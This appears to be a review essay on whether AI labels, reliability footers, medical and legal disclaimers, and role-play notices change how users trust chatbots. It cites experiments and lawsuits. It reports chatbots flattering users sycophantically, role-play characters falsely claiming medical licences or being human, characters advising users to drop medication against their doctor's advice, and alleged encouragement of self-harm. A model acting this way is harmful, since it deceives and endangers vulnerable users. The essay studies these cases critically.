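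There are exceptions. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, and strong arguments only partly made up for it. Together with the COVID-19 results, this suggests that people may mind taking advice from a machine when the subject is health.

### What European law requires

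Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after the British experiment ended. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This is a source label, like the notices that American states require for companion chatbots. Article 50 does not prescribe a design, and many companies will probably choose less prominent labels than the card and banners in the experiment.

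As adopted in 2024, the article waives this duty when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that AI was being used. The rule is therefore aimed at people who might mistake a chatbot for a human. In the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, the chatbot had considerably more influence when people thought it was a person, which suggests that protecting such people could matter. Many users already know that they are talking to an AI, and the British experiment suggests that the notice will barely change how much the chatbot persuades them.

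The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI does not cover its purpose, so a campaign can comply without telling voters that the chatbot has instructions to win them over. The EU's separate rules on political advertising come closer to requiring disclosure of intent. Advertisements must carry a label, the sponsor's name and, if they are targeted using personal data, an explanation of the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that these rules do not govern chatbots, but propose them as a model for a law that would.

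## Notices that a model can make mistakes

ChatGPT's standing notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", warns users that some answers may be wrong. Unlike a disclosure of a chatbot's purpose, it doesn't show which way the answers lean.

Reliability caveats come in three forms. A footer stays on the screen regardless of what the model writes. A caveat inside the answer, such as "I am not a doctor", appears in only some answers. An expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure about this dose", applies to one claim.

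### Lower trust and better judgement

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions, seven correctly and three wrongly. A reader who accepts all ten answers makes seven good decisions. If a caveat makes her wary and she rejects three answers at random, she will on average reject 2.1 right answers and 0.9 wrong ones. She then makes 5.8 good decisions, by accepting 4.9 right answers and rejecting 0.9 wrong ones. A researcher who measured only her trust would call the caveat a success, even though it led her to make fewer good decisions.

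Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured it with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

Suppose a model gives seven right answers and three wrong ones. A reader who rejects three at random follows, on average, 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. Now suppose the model expresses doubt about two of the wrong answers and one of the right ones, and she rejects those three instead. She follows six-sevenths of the right answers and a third of the wrong ones, for a ratio of about 2.6. She makes eight good decisions out of ten, following six right answers and rejecting two wrong ones.

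### The same notice on every answer

Spearing and colleagues tested ChatGPT's own notice and found that a misleading article kept about 90% of its influence when the notice was shown. The notice also did not significantly lower trust in AI-generated information. Everyone in the comparison read a misleading article, so the experiment could test whether the notice made people reject misleading information, but not whether it helped them distinguish it from accurate information.

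Bo and colleagues tested two kinds of notice. They gave 400 Americans two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and two photographs of jars full of chickpeas or jellybeans to count. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. The researchers chose a mix of good and bad advice. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw coloured highlighting on the words to which the model had given a low probability.

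The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. On the jar task, "followed" means the participant moved their answer more than halfway towards the advice.

| Task and notice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no notice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Logic, reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Logic, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
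| Jars, no notice | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Jars, reminder to verify | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Jars, highlighting | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |

The reminder significantly improved the ratio on the logic questions. It was the same for right and wrong advice, so it could help only by prompting people to check. It made little difference when people estimated the number of beans in a jar, perhaps because they couldn't count the beans hidden in the middle, whereas they could check the steps of an argument.

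The improvement may also be a fluke. It rests on two logic questions, and its p-value of 0.04 comes from one of twelve comparisons of this ratio between an intervention and the control group. Even if the improvement is real, it may not last. Participants saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to grow used to a permanent notice. They think such a notice may work best for new or occasional users.

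A more specific warning is not necessarily more effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. This is an extreme case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".

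The warning made people trust the chatbot less (d = −0.18 for moral trust) and think it less objective (d = −0.11). But it did not significantly reduce their belief that they had been in the right, which fell by 0.08 standard deviations, or increase their willingness to apologise or make amends. A version that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being did no better on either outcome. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

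The paper's title claims slightly more than its data support. The confidence interval for the change in participants' belief that they were right runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible. They also had no group that talked to a more even-handed chatbot, so the share of the chatbot's effect that remains with the notice is unknown.

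Teaching people about AI goes further than a one-line notice, but it has had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The two results need not conflict, because regulating one's use of a model is a broader skill than spotting its wrong answers.

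### Doubt about a particular claim

An expression of doubt can show readers which answer needs checking, which a footer cannot do. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research that found people were less likely to over-rely on wrong answers when the model expressed uncertainty with words like "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the phrasing.

A notice's effect should also depend on whether it casts doubt on the wrong claims. The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment can do this, because a model may give a word a low probability when several other words would have done equally well, which is little indication of whether the sentence is true. On the logic questions, people who saw the highlighting followed bad advice less often, but they seemed to follow good advice less often too, and the ratio between the two did not improve significantly.

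*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of showing confidence on 5,151 American AI users in June 2025. Each person saw one question and one answer, on caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day and putting it in direct sunlight, the opposite of the correct advice. Depending on the group, the answer came with a "high" or "low" confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for its sources, icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing.

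People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of incorrect ones at 3.63. The type of indicator affected trust only slightly, and this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

These averages probably understate the effect of confidence indicators, because they combine indicators of high and low confidence, which should push ratings in opposite directions. The experiment also can't show how much an accurate indicator would help, since the researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers.

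Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". For her, the label could discourage the checking that a footer is meant to encourage.

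Evidence that readers can inspect seems more useful than a statement of confidence. The review of organisation-backed advisers summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or when the wrong explanations contained contradictions.

### How often models add a caveat

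A caveat inside the answer would help readers if models added it mainly to their worse answers. Measurements of how often models add caveats vary widely, largely because researchers count different things.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "ask your doctor" did not count. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

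For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 and counted the disclaimers in the answers.

The most recent medical figures come from *Curbside Chatbots*, for which Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and counted both kinds of statement. For the legal study *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) built 65 scenarios from court cases and collected 26,910 responses from 23 models, some dating from 2023.

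| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, models from 2025 | Statement that the model is not a doctor or not qualified | 0.97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, published November 2026 | Statement that the model is not a doctor or not qualified | 11% |
| Reis and colleagues, July 2025 | Advice to see a professional | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, published November 2026 | Advice to see a professional | 85% |
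| Escher and colleagues, published November 2026 | Advice to consult a lawyer or legal aid | 81% |

Current models, then, seldom say they are unqualified, but they usually refer people to someone who is qualified. All four teams collected the models' answers through the companies' programming interfaces or by running the models themselves, so the figures exclude any footer notice that an app adds.

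How often models add disclaimers depends on the task as well as on how a disclaimer is defined. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about low back pain but in only 28% of answers that involved images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, however, GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found that late-2024 versions of the same model added disclaimers to only 1% to 2% of their answers about chest X-rays.

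Whether a user sees "I am not a doctor" also depends heavily on which model she uses. In Flathers and colleagues' audit, Qwen 3.5 Plus included such a statement in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, did so in fewer than 2%. A user who always uses one of these models will see the statement in nearly all of her answers or almost none, so it can't help her tell which answers to doubt.

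Few researchers have checked whether bad answers are more likely to contain disclaimers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case contained a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, but ten cases are too few to settle the question. Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted medical images more accurately added fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). That correlation is between models, so it does not help someone judge one model's answers.

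In Warren and colleagues' drug question, the correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, while the wrong one gave 500 mg, with up to 7,400 mg a day for some patients. Both ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional, so the advice could not help a reader tell which answer was wrong.

Advice to see a professional can still contain information about the user's situation. All four models that Reis and colleagues tested recommended care more urgently when symptoms were more serious. "Go to the emergency department now" is useful to someone with chest pain even if the rest of the answer is wrong. Some caveats concern a particular treatment. In the mental health audit, 541 answers mentioned benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and 539 of those warned of dependence, set a time limit or noted that other drugs should come first.

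Legal referrals seem less well matched to risk. In 22 of the 23 models, they became less common after the first message, by a median of 12.6 percentage points, although the later messages asked for equally risky help, such as drafting court documents. Escher and colleagues also conclude that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Lawyers who reviewed some of the conversations complained that the chatbots had failed to ask for essential facts, and a notice such as "consider consulting a lawyer" does not identify those facts.

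### Whom the notice protects

A notice that does so little for readers may mainly protect the company. In 1999, as Escher and colleagues recount, a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for creating documents such as wills, had practised law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer. Under such a rule, a notice can protect the company even if it doesn't change what users do.

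Many users also cannot follow the instruction to "check important info." Someone who asks about a drug because she doesn't know the dose can't check the answer against her own knowledge. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users, about 95% verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people always did.

Many models' answers no longer include "I am not a doctor," but the companies behind them may still be worried about lawsuits, since a footer and the terms of service may offer similar protection without cluttering every answer.

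Defenders of the notices can reply that the notices tell people what to expect. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants had not known that language models invent facts, so a footer would have told them something new. They seem to have lost trust when the survey showed them an example. Such people may be few, since only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust in language models.

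Other parts of the screen can also make an answer look reliable, which works against the footer. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that displayed the university's logo but showed its warning about errors only on the login page. It argues that the logo could lead users to think the university had approved the system and to be less cautious. A proper test would keep the notice the same and vary how authoritative the chatbot looks and sounds, but none of the experiments above did this.

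Another argument for warnings is that they prepare people for a later correction. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, the longer warning about AI's flaws had no significant effect by itself, but combining it with a later debunking worked better than the debunking alone (p = 0.047). When people received both, the article's remaining influence was no longer statistically detectable.

By the estimates given earlier, the warning and the correction together removed about as much of the article's influence as the sum of what each removed alone. Their effects may therefore have been separate, and the warning need not have made the correction more effective.

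That warning was also 301 words long. No participant in the study received the one-line footer followed by a correction, so the result does not show that the footer prepares people for one. Chatbot users also seldom get a correction.

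## Characters that a model plays

A reliability caveat covers answers that a chatbot gives in its own voice. On a role-playing platform, the chatbot speaks as a character, usually because the user wants it to, and the company posts a simulation notice to tell users that the character is invented. The notice is accurate, but it may not help users judge what the character tells them.

### A Roman senator

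Suppose a history student asks a chatbot to play a Roman senator speaking a month after Julius Caesar's murder. A banner above the chat reads, "Everything this character says is made up." The senator tells her that Caesar died in a hall attached to Pompey's theatre, that no general before Caesar had marched an army on Rome, and that a man owes more to his country than to his friends.

Caesar did die in that hall, so the banner is wrong there. A student who took the banner literally would leave a fairly surprising fact out of her essay. The claim about marching on Rome is false, because Sulla had done it in 88 BC, almost forty years before Caesar. But the banner covers the hall and the march in the same words, so it gives her no reason to check one more carefully than the other. Whether country comes before friendship is a moral question, so the label "made up" doesn't apply. Any good reasons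 the senator gives for his view are as good as they would be in a philosophy seminar.

Most people would read the banner more loosely, to mean that this senator never existed. That reading gives the student a reason to doubt anything she would believe only on his word. If he says he stood close enough to see Brutus hesitate, his claim gives her no evidence that Brutus did, because the senator is invented.

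The same is true of the Therapist character. A user who keeps the banner in mind has no reason to believe "I have helped hundreds of families like yours." But if the character suggests that her sister resents her for moving away, she will compare that idea with her own memories and may find several that fit. Those memories are real, even if they fit other explanations equally well, and the banner doesn't help her think of the other explanations.

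### How role-play differs from reading a novel

The people who picked up errors from altered stories only read them. In role-play, the user writes half of the scene, and some characters' descriptions also give the user a role. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against Character.AI, quotes the description of a character named Emilie: "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

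Users often bring their own lives into these scenes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom donated 4,664 chat sessions. Romantic role-play appeared in 68% of the sessions and seeking emotional or social support in 80%, so at least 48% contained both. Language models helped sort the chats, and the support figure may include scenes in which one invented character comforts another. But the users' own descriptions also suggest personal involvement. Among those who said they used chatbots mainly for entertainment, 53% described the relationship in terms such as "friend" or "emotional support".

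When a role-play user objects to a character's argument, the character can answer her with details she mentioned ten minutes earlier, whereas a lawyer in a written story can't respond to a reader who finds his argument weak.

The company also has to write its notice before the model generates the scene, so the notice has to be general, whereas the most effective warnings about popular films named specific errors.

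A disclaimer stays the same while the character's behaviour changes. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, tested five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, posing as a user who wanted to stop taking antidepressants. At first the characters discouraged harmful steps such as stopping abruptly, but two later supported tapering off the drug under the characters' own supervision and supplied a personalised plan. One of these two encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. Five conversations are too few to show how often this happens.

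A character can also contradict the disclaimer. Some Character.AI characters have said they are human when users asked. Readers of *Robinson Crusoe*, whose title page presented the book as "Written by Himself", could not ask Crusoe whether that was true.

This answer need not deceive anyone. A user who asks a pirate character whether he is a real pirate probably wants him to say "aye". But a worried user may ask the same question sincerely, and the text of the chat is the model's only evidence of which kind of answer she wants. The closest evidence on how people handle such a conflict comes from the magician experiment, in which many students who received contradictory accounts of Cyril apparently accepted both.

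### How people persuade themselves

A user who plays a part may also come up with her own arguments and be persuaded by them. Janis and King (1954), in *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change*, tested this with male college students in groups of three. Each student played a sincere believer and gave an informal talk from a prepared outline on one of three topics while the other two listened, so speakers and listeners received much the same information. The talks made predictions, such as that television would put most cinemas out of business. On two topics, the speakers moved further towards the prediction than the listeners did, and on the third there was little difference.

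Janis and King suspected that improvising was what mattered. In a 1956 experiment, some students read a script about military service and then improvised a talk from it, others read it aloud, and others only read it silently. The improvisers changed their opinions most. They were less satisfied with their performance than those who read aloud, so satisfaction does not explain the result.

One explanation is that someone playing a believer searches her memory only for reasons that support the belief, and chooses the ones she finds convincing. Greenwald and Albert (1968), in *Acceptance and Recall of Improvised Arguments*, found that people remembered their own improvised arguments better than another person's and thought their own were more original.

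Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable after arguing for something they do not believe, so they change the belief to match what they said. If this discomfort is the cause, a simulation notice might help, because it lets users excuse what they said as only a game. That excuse makes no difference if the cause is the one-sided search, because the user has already found the reasons.

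Two later experiments suggest that people can persuade themselves even when they have such an excuse. In *Effectiveness of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Smoking Habits and Attitudes*, Janis and Mann (1965) asked 14 young women who smoked to act out scenes in which a doctor told them they had lung cancer. Another 12 listened to a recording of one of these sessions. All of them knew that the diagnosis was invented. Two weeks later, the women who had acted reported smoking 10.5 fewer cigarettes a day, and the listeners 4.8 fewer. The groups were small, and the women counted their own cigarettes.

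Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions that assign sides at random. Experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue, and became more confident in it, though less than people in laboratory studies did. The shift persisted after an hour of debate and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. The debaters knew their sides had been assigned at random, which told them as clearly as any disclaimer could that they were playing a part.

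A notice about what the character says does not cover what the user says. Suppose the Therapist character asks a user for examples of her sister's resentment, and she recalls that her sister stopped calling after she got a new job. If the conversation strengthens her belief in that resentment by 10 points, 6 from the character's lines and 4 from her own examples, a notice that made her disregard everything the character said would still leave 4 of the 10 points, a residual share of 0.4.

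The people in these experiments argued for the side they were assigned, but a role-play user may argue against the character, and self-persuasion can then reduce the character's influence. In the British experiment with a campaign's chatbot, people who had read the chatbot's instructions argued back more and changed their minds less.

### Experiments with simulated people

In several experiments, people knowingly dealt with a simulated person and changed afterwards. In *Rehearsal* (Shaikh et al., 2024), people practised handling a conflict with an opponent played by a language model, while a control group received lecture material on the theory of conflict used in the practice. All 40 participants then had a conflict with a person working for the researchers. Compared with the control group, those who had practised used 67% fewer competitive tactics, which tend to escalate a conflict, and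 twice as many cooperative ones.

In *Future You* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2024), people chatted with a simulation of themselves in old age, which had an aged photograph and invented memories. Comparison groups used an ordinary chatbot or only filled in questionnaires. People who had talked to the older self reported less anxiety and a stronger connection to their future selves.

Even an imaginary conversation may reduce bias. In studies of imagined contact, people picture a pleasant meeting with a member of another group, such as a Muslim stranger, while a control group usually pictures something neutral. *A Meta-analytic Test of the Imagined Contact Hypothesis* (Miles and Crisp, 2014) combined more than 70 studies and found an average reduction in bias of d = 0.35. The effect may be smaller, since *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated one of the original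 experiments in dozens of laboratories and found an effect of only about 0.13.

None of these experiments varied the notice, and all the participants knew that the other person was simulated or imagined. The results therefore show that such encounters can change people who know this, but not how much more they would have changed if they had thought the person was real. Many participants may also have welcomed the change, since few people want to stay anxious or lose their temper in an argument. People who do not want a character to influence them may resist it more successfully.

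The conclusion that a simulation notice does little during role-play is therefore inferred from related research, mainly on fiction labels, AI labels and self-persuasion. A direct test would give people the same character with or without the notice, and compare both groups with people who had no chat. It should also vary whether the character admits to being an AI when asked. If the notice worked only with characters that admitted to being an AI, changing how characters answer that question would matter more than rewording the notice.

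### Characters that claim to be licensed

Michigan Public (2024) reported in December that Character.AI displayed, under the text box, a notice with the same wording about fiction as the archived terms of service.

The characters' claims about themselves conflict with this notice. In its opening message, quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's complaint, the Therapist character claimed to have been "working in therapy since 1999". All five characters in Hengesbach and Winters's test said conversations were confidential, although the company's policies allow it to share user data with third parties.

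According to the Pennsylvania Department of State, an investigator told the character Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it said that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a licence in Pennsylvania, and gave a licence number that was not valid there. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

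White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that characters on other platforms (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) all supplied a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. The reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one.

In theory, a simulation notice should work well against these claims, because the only evidence for Emilie's licence is Emilie's word. The tests don't show whether it does, because the testers checked what the characters would say and did not measure whether ordinary users believed it.

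A licence might also make a character's advice more persuasive, even if nobody believes the licence is real. Viewers of the deepfake witness seemed to judge her by her reputation even when they had been warned, so people may give more weight to advice from a fictional psychiatrist than from a fictional plumber.

### The notice in court

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversations with characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed (*Order*, 2025). At that stage, the court had to assume that her factual allegations were true.

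The company compared its characters to those in video games, which American law protects as speech. The court said the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and it was not prepared to hold at that stage of the case that they are. It also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in the chats.

Garcia's claim of deceptive practices relied on characters that insisted they were real people or presented themselves as mental health professionals. The court found that she had properly alleged deception, and it did not discuss the on-screen notice in that part of the ruling. But it noted that she never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters were licensed.

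She also claimed that the company had failed to warn her of the app's dangers, and said she would have kept her son from using it if she had known of them. A simulation notice does not give this warning, because a parent can read that a character's words are fiction without learning whether the app is safe for a child.

Accounts conflict on whether the boy understood that the character was not real. The complaint says that, like many children his age, he lacked the maturity to understand this. Kevin Roose (2024), in the New York Times article *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, reported that he did understand it, and that a message above the chats said everything characters say is made up. Either he did not understand the notice, or he understood it and became deeply attached anyway. The order settled neither this question nor whether the chats caused his death.

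In 2026, the company settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The settlements don't show whether a jury would have found the notice sufficient.

In an October 2026 filing in its lawsuit, Kentucky alleges that Character.AI characters sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

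In the Pennsylvania case, Character.AI's defence relies more openly on its notices. The company declined to discuss the lawsuit but said, according to PhillyVoice, that its site tells users the characters are not real people and that their words "should be treated as fiction". In the law firm Dechert's summary, the legal argument is that the characters are for role-play, every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, and a user who knows that an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

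This point is fair for someone who asks a model playing a pirate for tax advice, but it is about what users should do. Fiction can influence people in ways it shouldn't, as the kidnapping story did.

The argument may also fail to address Pennsylvania's case. The state accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, and the statute it cites lets the state seek a court order without showing that anyone was injured. The state therefore may not have to show that any patient believed Emilie.

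A New York bill, S7263A, would not let companies escape liability under it by telling people that they are using a "non-human chatbot system". It passed the state Senate in May 2026 and then went to the Assembly. Other states restrict AI therapy chatbots themselves. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

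Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Existing users would keep their characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts would not transfer.

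Forty attorneys general have warned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on what minors can do, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer could also remove the words about fiction from the notice. The twelve state laws on companion chatbots all require the company to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but that requirement alone would not prevent the change.

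## AI companions and reminders that they are not human

Suppose the Therapist character never claims to be licensed or human, and the user never forgets that it is a program. She describes a quarrel with her sister, and it replies that anyone would feel hurt in her place. She feels better and a little surer that she was right. Because she feels better, she doesn't ring her sister or the cousin who might have taken her sister's side.

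None of this depends on the user believing that the character is human. Kind words can comfort someone who knows that a program generated them, just as a recorded song can cheer up someone who knows that the singer isn't in the room. Feeling understood, validated or cared for makes one version of the quarrel more pleasant to believe, and it can replace a conversation with someone who would have disagreed. This user already knows that the companion is not human, so a reminder would not correct any false belief.

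Some experiments suggest that emotional support from an AI works even when people know its source. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes research in which talking about their feelings for 25 minutes helped people whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people described an emotional experience and then discussed it briefly by text. The researchers told them beforehand that their partner would be either another participant or an AI. Support from the AI shifted people's preferences about such conversations even when they had not chosen it.

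### Weizenbaum's secretary

This kind of influence is as old as chatbots. In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by following simple rules. Smithsonian magazine explains that it could turn a sentence beginning "I am" into a question beginning "How long have you been", whatever the rest of the sentence said. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote in 1967, in a passage that Berry and Ciston (2024) quote.

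The story gave rise to the term "ELIZA effect". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Weizenbaum concluded that even a short exposure could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

His secretary's request doesn't show that she was deluded, since people also want privacy when they write a diary. The anecdote itself is also uncertain. Berry and Ciston considered whether she was a composite or an invention, though they later became fairly sure they knew her name.

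According to IEEE Spectrum, users still felt intimacy with ELIZA after Weizenbaum told them how it worked and that it understood nothing. By contrast, explaining the tricks in Cyril's séance lowered students' belief in psychic powers, because the tricks accounted for all the apparent evidence for those powers. Explaining ELIZA removes the evidence that it understands, but the user has still put a worry into words and felt some relief.

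The ELIZA effect and the influence of feeling supported can occur separately. One user may know that her companion is a program and still think it has feelings for her, while another may find its replies comforting even though she thinks it feels nothing. A notice could correct the first user's belief, but the second user doesn't have that mistaken belief.

### A warning about flattery

The sycophancy experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people can resist validation when warned in a notice to expect it. In eight-message conversations with a chatbot, 2,610 participants discussed quarrels in which it was unclear who was at fault, such as one over excluding somebody or interfering in someone else's business. The chatbot took the user's side and had instructions not to suggest steps such as apologising unless asked.

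Only the banner above the chat varied:

1. **No banner.**
2. **AI banner.** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
3. **Sycophancy warning.** The banner said that the chatbot was AI and might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong.
4. **Warning with harms.** The same banner added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves, which together measured their willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how far each banner changed the average compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

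| Outcome | AI banner | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
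| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, but both stronger warnings made people less inclined to use the chatbot again.

Three of the six intervals for belief and willingness to repair the conflict include an improvement of more than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers cared about. The clearest failure was the warning that mentioned harms, which probably raised willingness to repair by no more than 0.09.

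Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence on them. The evidence for this is weak for participants' belief that they had been right. The two stronger warnings lowered ratings of trust and objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered this belief by 0.08 or 0.09. The intervals for both effects on belief include a fall of 0.18, so the warnings may have affected belief as much as trust. If the groups were about equal in size, the combined estimate for the two warnings is a fall of about 0.085, with an interval from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.01. The conclusion is better supported for repairing the conflict, where the estimates were close to zero and pointed in different directions.

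One of the researchers' three explanations for the weak results is that a warning may change people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while the chatbot influences them through their feelings. This fits the data, because neither warning significantly reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt. The researchers also cite earlier research which found that flattery affected people who recognised it as insincere.

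People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users but doubt that it is flattering them. Someone who sincerely believes she behaved well will take "you were right" as a correct answer. The third explanation is that a warning makes people think they understand the system and so rely on it more willingly. The experiment did not test these explanations against each other.

### When the relationship lasts for months

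The sycophancy experiment used eight messages about one quarrel, which makes it weak evidence about a companion that someone talks to every evening. Over a long relationship, a warning might become less effective as the user grows attached and gets used to seeing it. It might also become more believable, because a user whose companion has agreed with them about everything for three months may start to doubt that agreement. The experiment's warnings did not last long enough to show either effect.

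Longer studies have examined the effects of companions but have not tested reminders that they are not human. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

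Other results are less reassuring. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week study of 981 people. It found no significant differences between kinds of chatbot or kinds of conversation, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

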